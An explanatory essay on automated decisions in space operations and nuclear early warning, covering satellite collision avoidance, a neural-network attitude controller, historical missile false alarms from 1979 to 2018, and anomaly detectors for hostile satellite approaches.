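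SpaceX disputed this account in a letter to the FCC that April, saying that the collision probability had never passed the threshold for a manoeuvre and that the satellites would have missed each other even if neither had moved. It described the episode as successful coordination between the two companies' engineers, not a near miss. Ormsbee, who teaches law at the US Air Force Academy, calls the approach dangerously close, which is nearer to OneWeb's version. The companies may disagree about the risk partly because different tracking measurements can give very different probabilities for the same approach. In both versions, people had to agree which satellite would move.

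SpaceX now has a standing arrangement for satellites that pass through its orbits. The other operator is responsible for moving while the approach is still some way off, and SpaceX takes over as it gets closer. This leaves the Starlink satellite time to dodge if the other satellite hasn't moved far enough. The two companies must agree to the arrangement beforehand, but they don't need to negotiate each case. Outside such agreements, Starlink does nearly all of the dodging, and SpaceX says other operators' satellites moved for it fewer than 20 times in six months.

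Automatic avoidance works less well if the other operator also has thousands of satellites that use it. Oktenli says one fleet's manoeuvre can make another fleet's forecast wrong and prompt a second manoeuvre, which creates new close approaches. He doesn't think a chain reaction is inevitable. Operators could reduce the risk by telling each other who has agreed to move and when that agreement expires. The messages also have to arrive. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* recounts how an ESA science satellite had to dodge a Starlink satellite in 2019, partly because of a bug in the system the two operators used to communicate.

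Ormsbee argues that automatic manoeuvres leave no time for the consultations that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires before potentially harmful interference with another country's activities. This is true of some late warnings, but operators often know about a close approach days ahead. He also cites a demonstration by Astroscale, a Japanese company developing debris removal, in which he says AI made independent decisions about approaching an object. He thinks this raises questions of liability and consent, which would be pressing if the object belonged to someone else. But Astroscale's first debris-removal demonstration, ELSA-d, used a target that the company had launched with it, so the case is weak evidence of a conflict between operators.

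### Unannounced manoeuvres and missing data

A satellite can't avoid an object if the prediction of that object's path is wrong. Digi24's *SpaceX critică operatorii care lansează sateliți, dar nu le dezvăluie traiectoria* reports on an October 2026 speech by Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive in charge of Starlink. He compared debris to obstacles on a road, which an operator can track and avoid, but said an operator can't avoid a satellite that manoeuvres without warning.

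Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* summarises two examples SpaceX described that month. On 1 October 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 kilometres from another satellite. Four and a half hours beforehand, the other satellite changed course, which cut the predicted distance to 57 metres. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change within an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved far enough to pass 1 kilometre away.

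In August 2026, an updated warning reached another Starlink satellite only 30 minutes before the approach, too late to use its thrusters. The satellite turned its body and solar panels edge-on to present the smallest possible target. This reduces R in the formula above, and halving R cuts the probability of collision to a quarter. The satellites passed 134 metres apart.

SpaceX says that Starlink satellites encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites from other operators in 2026, and that the operators shared predicted paths for only about half of them. Over six months, it counted around 164,000 approaches within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre. Not all of these were dangerous, but Tesla Mag explains that Starlink would have lacked the information to respond if one of the manoeuvres had put the satellites on a collision course.

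The failures in SpaceX's July filing fit this picture. In 22 cases, a Starlink satellite did not reduce the risk of collision as intended:

- Twelve involved inconsistent radar tracking. Five of these concerned a single object with long booms and an elongated orbit.
- Five involved newly launched satellites. Days or weeks can pass between the end of the safety checks for a launch and the first routine checks on the satellites it releases.
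- Two involved other operators' manoeuvring satellites. One operator had published an inaccurate path, and the other, a Russian operator, had published none.
- Three occurred because the website that distributes the warnings was temporarily down.

SpaceX attributed none of the 22 failures to a Starlink satellite's own thrusters or software. The true number of failures could be higher, because SpaceX can only count a failure if it knows there was a risk to reduce. The figures also come from SpaceX, which has an interest in showing that other operators are to blame and wants regulators to require the same disclosures from its competitors.

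In December 2025, a satellite from a Chinese rocket passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and Nicolls said that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing operators. CAS Space, which launched the rocket, replied that it chooses its launch times to avoid known objects. It added that the approach, if confirmed, took place nearly 48 hours after the satellites had separated from the rocket, when its job was over. Both accounts appear in Thubron's *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has*. They can both be true, because a launch company may check the flight carefully while nobody takes responsibility for the next two days. Three of the 22 failures in SpaceX's filing involved satellites from a launch of the same type of rocket that week.

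SpaceX has had a similar dispute with Amazon, which is building its own constellation. SpaceX complained to the FCC that Starlink satellites had to make 30 manoeuvres within hours of a launch in February 2026 because Amazon had released its satellites too high and shared too little information about them. Amazon replied that SpaceX had caused the congestion by lowering Starlink satellites, and that SpaceX had itself launched Amazon satellites to a similar height. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Amazon Clash on Satellite Collision Risks* (2026) reports that Amazon denied breaking any rules but agreed to aim lower on later launches.

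Starlink can't solve all of this with better software. SpaceX uses cameras on its satellites to track nearby objects, which helps it notice a manoeuvre soon after it happens but not before. No global treaty requires operators to share their plans. Some operators keep them secret for commercial reasons, and others can't get their government's permission to share them. Altagrove's *SpaceX*, an article on the company's previous filing, describes operators who would rather not deal with a private company. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs has therefore acted as a go-between in several close approaches.

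### A neural network controls a satellite's orientation

Fault protection and collision avoidance mostly follow rules that people wrote. In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that it had let a neural network directly control which way a satellite pointed. AFRL (2026) sent the network by radio to a CubeSat, a very small satellite, that was already in orbit. The network did not choose the satellite's orbit or mission, and AFRL does not describe it as responding to an anomaly.

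Satellites have long controlled their own orientation, so the new element was the learned controller. A conventional controller calculates its commands from equations that engineers designed for the satellite. AFRL trained its network through reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and receives higher scores for better results. The laboratory tested it extensively in simulations and on the ground before the flight. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar test, in which a controller trained in simulation controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit.

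AFRL says that the network pointed the satellite as the mission required and avoided hazardous conditions "within a single orbit and without human intervention". It doesn't give an exact duration, but an orbit at that height takes roughly an hour and a half. The announcement also gives no figures for pointing accuracy or for how the network compared with a conventional controller. A single short test is limited evidence for AFRL's claim that the flight proved the "foundational capabilities" of neural-network control.

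The flight carried two kinds of safeguard. A "watchdog" looks for situations in which nobody has verified the network's behaviour, and is meant to switch to a backup system when it finds one. "Guardrails" monitor the satellite and the network's commands, and are meant to step in when either approaches a limit engineers set. Both ran in "shadow mode", in which AFRL recorded how they would have responded but did not let them take control. The flight could therefore show when the safeguards would have intervened, but not whether the satellite would have recovered safely if they had.

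## What happened when missile warning gave false alarms?

A satellite that dodges another one needlessly wastes a little propellant, but a false missile warning can send bomber crews running to their aircraft, and at worst it could lead a government to fire nuclear weapons at a country that has not attacked. The United States and the Soviet Union both left that decision to people, but they relied on computers to detect an attack, and several times the computers gave false warnings.

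### How a warning reaches a decision

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated a run of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explains how the American system worked. Satellites detected the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor and compared it with the glow of earlier Soviet launches. Radars on the ground then checked for the missile itself. Coastal radars would detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes, and northern radars would detect land-based missiles several minutes after that. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one could take much less.

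Most of the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles. Their duty officers could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with data from some of the sensors.

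If anything looked suspicious, the duty officers talked it over in a Missile Display Conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to protect the forces. The president joined only at the third level, the Missile Attack Conference, which nobody had ever convened.

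The designers wanted two kinds of sensor because they give false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud could cause two false alarms in a row from the same satellite, but it wouldn't cause one from a radar, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence of an attack than a second reading from either. The disadvantage is that waiting for the radar leaves less time to respond. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the northern radars only about 15.

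Hart and Goldwater also published official counts of the duty officers' conferences. In 1979, the officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 and 69. Over those 18 months, they averaged nearly seven routine conferences a day and about two a week about possible threats. Some routine conferences followed planned changes to the sensors, so not all were false alarms. NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by its own equipment until June 1980, and its staff guessed that there were two or three a year.

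Four alarms in those 18 months each led to a Threat Assessment Conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because the defence secretary's memo from that week describes only a display conference.

No attack came, so every warning of one was false and the system's precision was zero. Even an excellent detector would have zero precision if it had raised a single false alarm and no attack had come. The counts also can't measure the system's recall, because there has never been a real attack for it to detect.

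### Imaginary attacks inside NORAD's computers

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to the White House. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches or missiles. The officers in the Threat Assessment Conference concluded that the warning was false less than six minutes after the first alarm. An Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time as eight minutes.

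Ten fighters took off in response. The aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski believed the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive linked the story to the November alarm, but that date has since come into question.

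The exact cause remained unknown. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that after months of testing his staff still couldn't reproduce the failure, and that it might have been a human error, a computer error or both. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the false alarm, but there was no money for one. Afterwards it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

The next failure was in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent the posts messages to check that the lines were open. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a computer chip worth less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began an investigation.

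Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together a timeline of the 3 June 1980 false alarm from declassified records, which sometimes disagree. At about 2:25 in the morning, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared and the crews shut down their engines, but the display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles. A little later, it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

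The officers had good reason to disbelieve the numbers, since no sensor had detected a launch, the figures didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and they differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognized the false alarm within minutes. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference 24 minutes after the first alarm. According to the senators, this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered its own procedures, and a flying command post in the Pacific took off although NORAD had already judged the data to be false. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

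NORAD's own screens had never shown the false missiles because, as the Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains, their information came by a route that bypassed the faulty equipment. When SAC telephoned to ask about the missiles, NORAD could truthfully reply that it saw none, but it couldn't see the messages it was sending. It later installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to test the lines.

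NORAD first added software to catch the error, then ran the system as it had been on 3 June to find the source. On 6 June the false missiles appeared again. The new software didn't stop them, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again in an alert that lasted 17 minutes. Investigators blamed the chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD hadn't been able to make it fail again in tests. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD's changes had not ended false events.

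Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised the computer error and prevented any irrevocable action. But Podvig asks why, if everyone knew the data were wrong, the officers took so long to end the alert and SAC sent its crews out again three days later. He thinks the officers gave too much weight to their procedures. Their checklists had no option for a display they didn't trust and couldn't explain.

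SAC's first response on 3 June supports Podvig's point. The duty officer's instructions were to alert the crews at any sign of an attack, so the alert was close to a pre-authorised action. A person gave the order but didn't check the warning first. Alerting the crews was a sensible precaution in one respect, because bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape and starting their engines was easy to reverse.

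### When one sensor is wrong

The direct feeds from the sensors exposed both of the errors inside NORAD, but a false alarm is harder to recognise when the error comes from a sensor. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US west coast reported that a missile from a submarine would land off Oregon. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) notes that the radar had indicated high confidence. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the conference call. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He also noted that, under the rules, the duty officer should have called in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, which the officer had considered but not yet done.

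The best-known false alarm occurred on the night of 26 September 1983, when a computer at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported four more. Relations between the two countries were very tense at the time. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) mentions American plans to station new missiles in Europe and a forthcoming NATO exercise that worried Soviet officials.

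Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but they couldn't see any missiles in the satellite's images. Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he didn't expect a surprise attack, thought a real one would involve far more than five missiles, and had doubts about the satellites, which had officially entered service only nine months earlier. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

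By the time Petrov gave his assessment, the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, so he could only tell his superiors whether to believe it.

Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. There is good evidence that his judgment was useful. The system was designed to let computers assess the data, and Petrov contradicted them without knowing how his superiors would react. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the alarm could otherwise have led Soviet leaders to issue a "preliminary command". This command would have unlocked the system for sending launch orders, which was kept locked in peacetime.

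That command was not an order to launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the Soviet Union had decided around 1970 to retaliate only after an attack had landed. After a preliminary command, the General Staff would have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could have chosen not to respond. Other false alarms had reached the General Staff before, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on this one. Podvig thinks somebody would probably have recognised the mistake even if Petrov hadn't.

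The objection is convincing as far as launch procedure goes. Petrov's report still mattered, because a preliminary command at such a tense time would have removed one of the barriers to a launch. But the country's safety didn't depend on his intuition alone, because the decision to wait for explosions protected it even if every sensor and duty officer was wrong.

That protection depends on policy, which can change. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has said that Russia may use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that the statement is partly meant to keep adversaries uncertain and that the basic procedure hasn't changed. If the procedure has changed, an officer in Petrov's position would have much more influence over the outcome.

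### Real rockets and mistaken intentions

An alarm can be false even when two kinds of sensor correctly detect a real rocket. In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of an exercise. Early tracking showed that one of them might land anywhere in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and the president's flying command post started to roll. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles would land in the Soviet Union. The sensors had worked properly, but the officers needed more tracking data to tell where the missiles would land.

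On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket launched from the site before, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a path towards the North Pole. A Russian early-warning radar detected it, and the system appears to have raised an alarm. A missile from a submarine in nearby waters could have reached Moscow in perhaps 15 minutes. According to the usual account, the alarm ended when several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia.

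Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The launch is a good example of a rare nominal event, like a planned manoeuvre that sets off a satellite's anomaly detector. A more accurate radar would also have detected the rocket. The operators needed the launch schedule, and Norway changed its notification procedure afterwards.

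The Russian response is less certain. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for communicating with military leaders and authorising a preliminary command. Many accounts treat this as the only time a leader has activated such a device in response to a possible attack. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used it. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed the claim, and there is some evidence that officials showed him how the terminal worked the day after the launch. No account claims that he issued the preliminary command.

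### Hawaii's missile alert

People sometimes cause a false alarm instead of correcting one. On 13 January 2018, a warning officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and saying that this was not a drill. No sensor had detected a missile. Investigators from the Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor had begun an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message, which included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer said he had believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked yes when prompted to confirm.

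The US military told state officials within minutes that there was no missile, but people waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones. A missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive. The agency had prepared a message for an attack but none for a false alarm, and its staff spent part of the delay finding out whether they needed federal approval to send a correction.

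Human approval failed as a safeguard because one person, acting on a mistaken belief, both sent and approved the alert. A second officer who had checked with the military first might have stopped it, as might software that blocked live warnings during a drill or when there was no sensor data. The alert was not connected to any weapons, so the case isn't direct evidence of how a nuclear command would respond. It does show that a human decision can be wrong for reasons unrelated to computers, and that knowing an alarm is false doesn't help the public until somebody can correct it.

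### How much does the good record prove?

None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch. The usual conclusion is that human judgment works, and Brown drew it himself after the 1979 alarm. But the record is less reassuring than it looks. If ten serious alarms pass without a launch, the chance of a launch could still be as high as 26% for each one, because

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even at that level of danger, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through all ten safely, so the absence of a launch is weak evidence by itself that the danger was low. Nobody thinks the danger was that high, and the procedures give good reason to believe it was much lower.

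The known cases are also a selected sample. If a false alarm had started a nuclear war, few historians might have survived to study it, and alarms that someone dismissed in seconds often left no record. Soviet documents are especially scarce, so Podvig relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, which include some little-known cases. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran a simulated Chinese missile attack for a visiting official without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and staff at all but one recognised the mistake.

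Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the American false alarms might have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, according to the National Security Archive. Unrelated evidence could then have seemed to confirm a false alarm. An American alert might also have alarmed the Soviet Union. After the November 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was needlessly insulting and worried that officials had become complacent about false alarms.

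None of these warning systems used modern machine learning. The 1980 failure was in a communications device, and the Soviet satellite software followed rules that engineers had written. The cases therefore can't show how often a machine-learning detector would be wrong. Such a detector might have handled the unusual lighting in 1983 better if its training data had included enough similar images, but it would not have helped in 1980, when the faulty chip was downstream of the detectors.

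A learned system could also make mistakes that are harder to recognise. The officers in June 1980 could see that the numbers on their display made no sense. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the display had instead shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment. Telephoning NORAD might not have helped, because the people there might not have known how the software had reached its conclusion. Experiments on automation bias, discussed in the section after next, give some idea of how people respond to that kind of advice.

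### What governments have promised

Governments have made several commitments to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement with no means of verification.

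In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. About 115 countries voted for it, fewer than ten voted against it, including the United States and Russia, and more than 40 abstained. Such resolutions are not legally binding, so the vote is better evidence of widespread concern than of any restriction on the countries with the largest arsenals.

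The statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that might prompt it. A president would still comply with the statement by approving retaliation recommended by software that had combined the data from every satellite and radar and concluded that an attack was under way. The president would have a few minutes to judge a conclusion that nobody could check. The Pentagon went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, committing to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

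Even a promise to keep a person in the loop does not specify what that person must be able to do. In June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to respond to any sign of attack. After the false alarms, SAC required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sending the crews to their aircraft.

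## Could an automatic response in orbit cause an international crisis?

American officers recognised the false missile warnings of June 1980 partly because they could compare them with data from the sensors. A satellite that responds to an alarm by itself may act before anyone makes such a comparison. Critics of automatic responses fear that this could start a conflict between countries, even if the satellite carries no weapon. Their argument is a chain of five events:

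1. A satellite behaves strangely, and the cause is unclear.
2. Its software, or its operators, take the anomaly for an attack.
3. The satellite responds automatically, for example by changing its orbit.
4. Another country mistakes the response for a hostile act.
5. That country retaliates.

Suppose a charged particle disables the infrared sensor on an American early-warning satellite while a Russian satellite is passing nearby. The American satellite's software classifies the failure as an attack and fires the thrusters. Russian controllers see an American military satellite change course close to their own, suspect it is about to interfere with it, and jam the American satellite's radio link. The United States has now lost contact with a warning satellite and has real evidence of Russian interference, although the original fault was natural.

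There is no public record of this whole sequence happening. It is less likely than any single event in it, because each event has to follow from the one before. Suppose that each of the four events after the anomaly has a one-in-ten chance. Then one ambiguous anomaly in 10,000 ends in retaliation. If the satellite responds every time its software infers an attack, the figure rises to one in 1,000. In a serious crisis, when both sides expect the worst, each of the other three events might have a one-in-two chance, which would raise the figure to one in eight. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how political tension could matter even more than automation.

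### Faults and attacks can look the same

Satellites often malfunction without being attacked. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, parts wear out, and other transmitters accidentally interfere with radio signals. An enemy can cause similar problems by jamming the satellite's signal (drowning it in noise) or hacking its computers, and the telemetry may look the same in every case.

Bailey and Tinney (2026), in *SpaceCOP*, a talk about software that looks for intruders on board a spacecraft, listed innocent and hostile explanations for the same observations. Both work at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government on space. These are some of their examples:

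| Observation | Possible fault or harmless cause | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite's clock jumps | A drifting oscillator or a bad time update | False time signals |
| A sensor gives an abnormal value | Radiation, a broken sensor or poor calibration | Someone altering the data |
| An unfamiliar program starts running | A restart, a software defect or maintenance | Malicious software |
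| The processor is overloaded | Recovery from a fault or a heavy workload | An attempt to exhaust the computer |
| Data arrive late or not at all | Poor radio conditions or congestion | Jamming or a flood of false messages |

Bailey and Tinney conclude that an anomaly is "evidence, not attribution". Even with encryption, an intruder who controls the ground station can send commands with valid credentials. The intruder could also alter the telemetry that engineers would use to find out what went wrong.

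Evidence from a separate source could prevent a fault from being mistaken for an attack. If a solar storm caused the failure, instruments elsewhere would have recorded the storm, and other satellites in similar orbits might have failed too. Several receivers working together can locate a jammer, although its location doesn't reveal who ordered the jamming. Engineers can also compare the commands the satellite received with a log stored outside the ground station.

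Collecting this evidence takes time. On the morning that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The failure was immediately obvious, but the United States, Britain and the European Union didn't publicly blame Russia until May. Part of that delay was probably diplomatic, since governments don't always announce what they know. Even so, software on a satellite would have had seconds or minutes to reach a conclusion that took investigators far longer.

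### Detecting an approach does not reveal its purpose

Satellites on crossing orbits regularly pass each other without manoeuvring, but one that follows another closely has usually manoeuvred to do so. Tracking data might therefore seem clearer evidence of hostility than telemetry. The US military publishes a catalogue of the orbits of most known objects. In 2019 and 2020, the Russian satellites Cosmos 2542 and 2543 shadowed an American national-security satellite, and researchers have since tried to detect such behaviour automatically.

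*PairWatch* (Kwon and Yoon, 2026) describes a detector that examines satellites in pairs. Software that checks satellites one at a time can miss a spying satellite's approach to a target that never manoeuvres, and it can mistake an ordinary orbital correction for a threat. For each pair, the detector takes 14 days of catalogue data and calculates, for every hour, how quickly the distance between the satellites is changing, their relative speed, and the angle between their orbits. It ignores the distance itself because some harmless satellites fly closer together than hostile ones do.

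A neural network then reconstructs these measurements, and a poor reconstruction raises the anomaly score. The new part of the design helps the network compare hours when the satellites moved in similar ways, even if those hours were days apart. It also treats an approach and a retreat at the same speed as similar motion, because an inspection usually includes both.

The main test used 11 real close-approach windows, all involving Russian inspector satellites, and 82 windows of routine behaviour, such as orbital corrections and neighbouring Starlink satellites. PairWatch scored every real approach higher than every routine case. Three other neural networks did not, and a traditional rule based on approach speed did worse than chance. Examining satellites in pairs therefore looks like a good idea, but the perfect result is much weaker evidence for it than it seems.

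The lowest-scoring real approach was only 0.010 above the highest-scoring routine case. Kwon and Yoon drew 1,000 random samples from the same 93 windows and found a gap every time, which they take as proof that the result doesn't depend on the small sample. But every sample had to show a gap, because every real approach in the original set scored higher than every routine case.

A detector with a fairly high false-alarm rate could also have passed the test by luck. If it wrongly flagged 3.6% of routine windows, its chance of making no mistakes in 82 would still be

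(1 − 0.036)⁸² ≈ 0.05

By the same reasoning, a detector that missed almost a quarter of real approaches would have about a 5% chance of catching all 11. These calculations assume the windows are independent, but the 11 approaches came from two groups of satellites, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Kwon and Yoon suggest checking about 6,000 objects against their ten nearest neighbours, or about 60,000 pairs. A false-alarm rate of 3.6% would produce about 2,160 false alarms in every scan. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 60, and most scans might contain no hostile approach. Analysts could still find a list of 60 alarms useful to review, but it would be a very poor reason to fire thrusters or jam a radio link.

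More data would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't reveal why a satellite was approaching. The 82 routine windows leave out TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two German radar satellites that sometimes fly within 120 metres of each other. When Kwon and Yoon included them, every method did little better than chance at telling the pair's flights from real inspections. The two satellites repeatedly approach and separate, as an inspection satellite does. Kwon and Yoon say that only the mission's purpose would distinguish the two cases, and orbital data don't contain it.

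A close approach flagged by PairWatch may not be hostile, as the PairWatch paper's own examples show. The paper defines a hostile approach as one to a satellite that the approaching operator doesn't own. Yet it describes its 11 real cases as episodes between Russian inspector satellites, so both satellites in each pair appear to have been Russian. It also cites the high score of a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, as evidence that the method works for other countries. PairWatch had detected a real close approach, but Shijian-21 wasn't attacking. It was docking with a dead Chinese navigation satellite, which it towed out of the way.

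According to Axios' *New AI system hunts for satellites behaving oddly in space*, Slingshot Aerospace says its commercial product Agatha can deduce the intentions of suspect satellites. Agatha compares each satellite with the others in its constellation and works backwards from a series of manoeuvres to a strategy that would explain them. Slingshot had few real examples, so it trained the software on 60 years' worth of simulated data that included invented bad actors. In tests on real data, operators confirmed that satellites Agatha had picked out were malfunctioning or changing missions. This is evidence that Agatha can find unusual satellites, but not that it can identify hostile intentions.

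Researchers have also used similar software to look for signs of war in the behaviour of a whole country's satellites. Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, trained a separate model for each of 2,544 Russian objects. The models flagged 0.19% of observations in one six-month period and 3.01% in the next, which ended with the invasion of Ukraine. The researchers concluded that, before the war, Russia had changed how it used its satellites.

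The comparison is unfair because the models were trained on data from the first period but not the second, and almost any model fits its training data better than new data. The number of anomalies jumped from 671 in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, just after the training data ended. Over the two years after the invasion, the anomaly rate reached 27.83%, which could reflect the war or models that were going out of date. A comparison with another country's satellites, or with a peaceful year, would have helped to separate the two explanations. One of the most striking anomalies was a small educational satellite built by a Russian university.

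### Warning satellites with two jobs

A mistaken reading is more dangerous if the satellite is part of a country's defence against nuclear attack. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed this argument in a 2018 article on what he calls entanglement. He means that nuclear and conventional forces increasingly depend on the same systems, and that conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces.

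American early-warning satellites are one of Acton's main examples. They detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and help missile defences shoot down the conventional ones. In a regional war, an enemy might attack such a satellite so that its conventional missiles could get through. The United States would also lose some of its warning of nuclear attack, and might think the enemy was preparing one. He calls this problem "misinterpreted warning". The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review added to the danger by including attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead to a nuclear response.

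Acton's argument is convincing about motives, because both sides could be acting sensibly from their own point of view. But it is based on how the systems work and what governments say about them, since no country has attacked another's warning satellites in a war. Losing one satellite also wouldn't blind the United States, which has several, as well as ground radars. A government with working sensors would have less reason to assume the worst.

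Entanglement could make an automatic response riskier in two ways. A natural fault in a warning satellite could look like the start of a nuclear attack. And if software jammed another country's satellite to protect its own, it might cut a link that the other country used for nuclear orders as well as ordinary messages, which the software's designers might have no way of knowing.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, expects countries at war to attack the networks of sensors and computers that their rivals depend on. It argues that they would need to avoid blinding a nuclear-armed rival, because this might set off a fast, automated system for launching the rival's weapons.

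### China's complaint about Starlink

Countries have already quarrelled over unexplained manoeuvres. In December 2021, China told the UN secretary-general that its space station had moved twice that year, on 1 July and 21 October, to avoid Starlink satellites. Astronauts were on board both times. The first satellite had descended over several weeks from its usual altitude of about 555 kilometres to about 382, close to the station's. The second was manoeuvring continuously, and China said it didn't know the satellite's plan and couldn't judge the error in its predicted path.

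The United States replied in January 2022 that it had found no significant probability of collision in either case, so no emergency warning was needed. It also said it was unaware of any attempt by China to contact the US military or Starlink's operators about the approaches. China's foreign ministry answered that Chinese officials had sent several emails and received no reply.

The two governments may both have been honest about the risk. Like SpaceX and OneWeb, they may have relied on different tracking data, and the operator of a crewed station has good reason to move at a lower probability of collision than the operator of an ordinary satellite. But uncertainty about the satellites' plans also led to suspicion. Ormsbee mentions a Chinese source who questioned whether SpaceX was deliberately testing China's sensitivity to close approaches.

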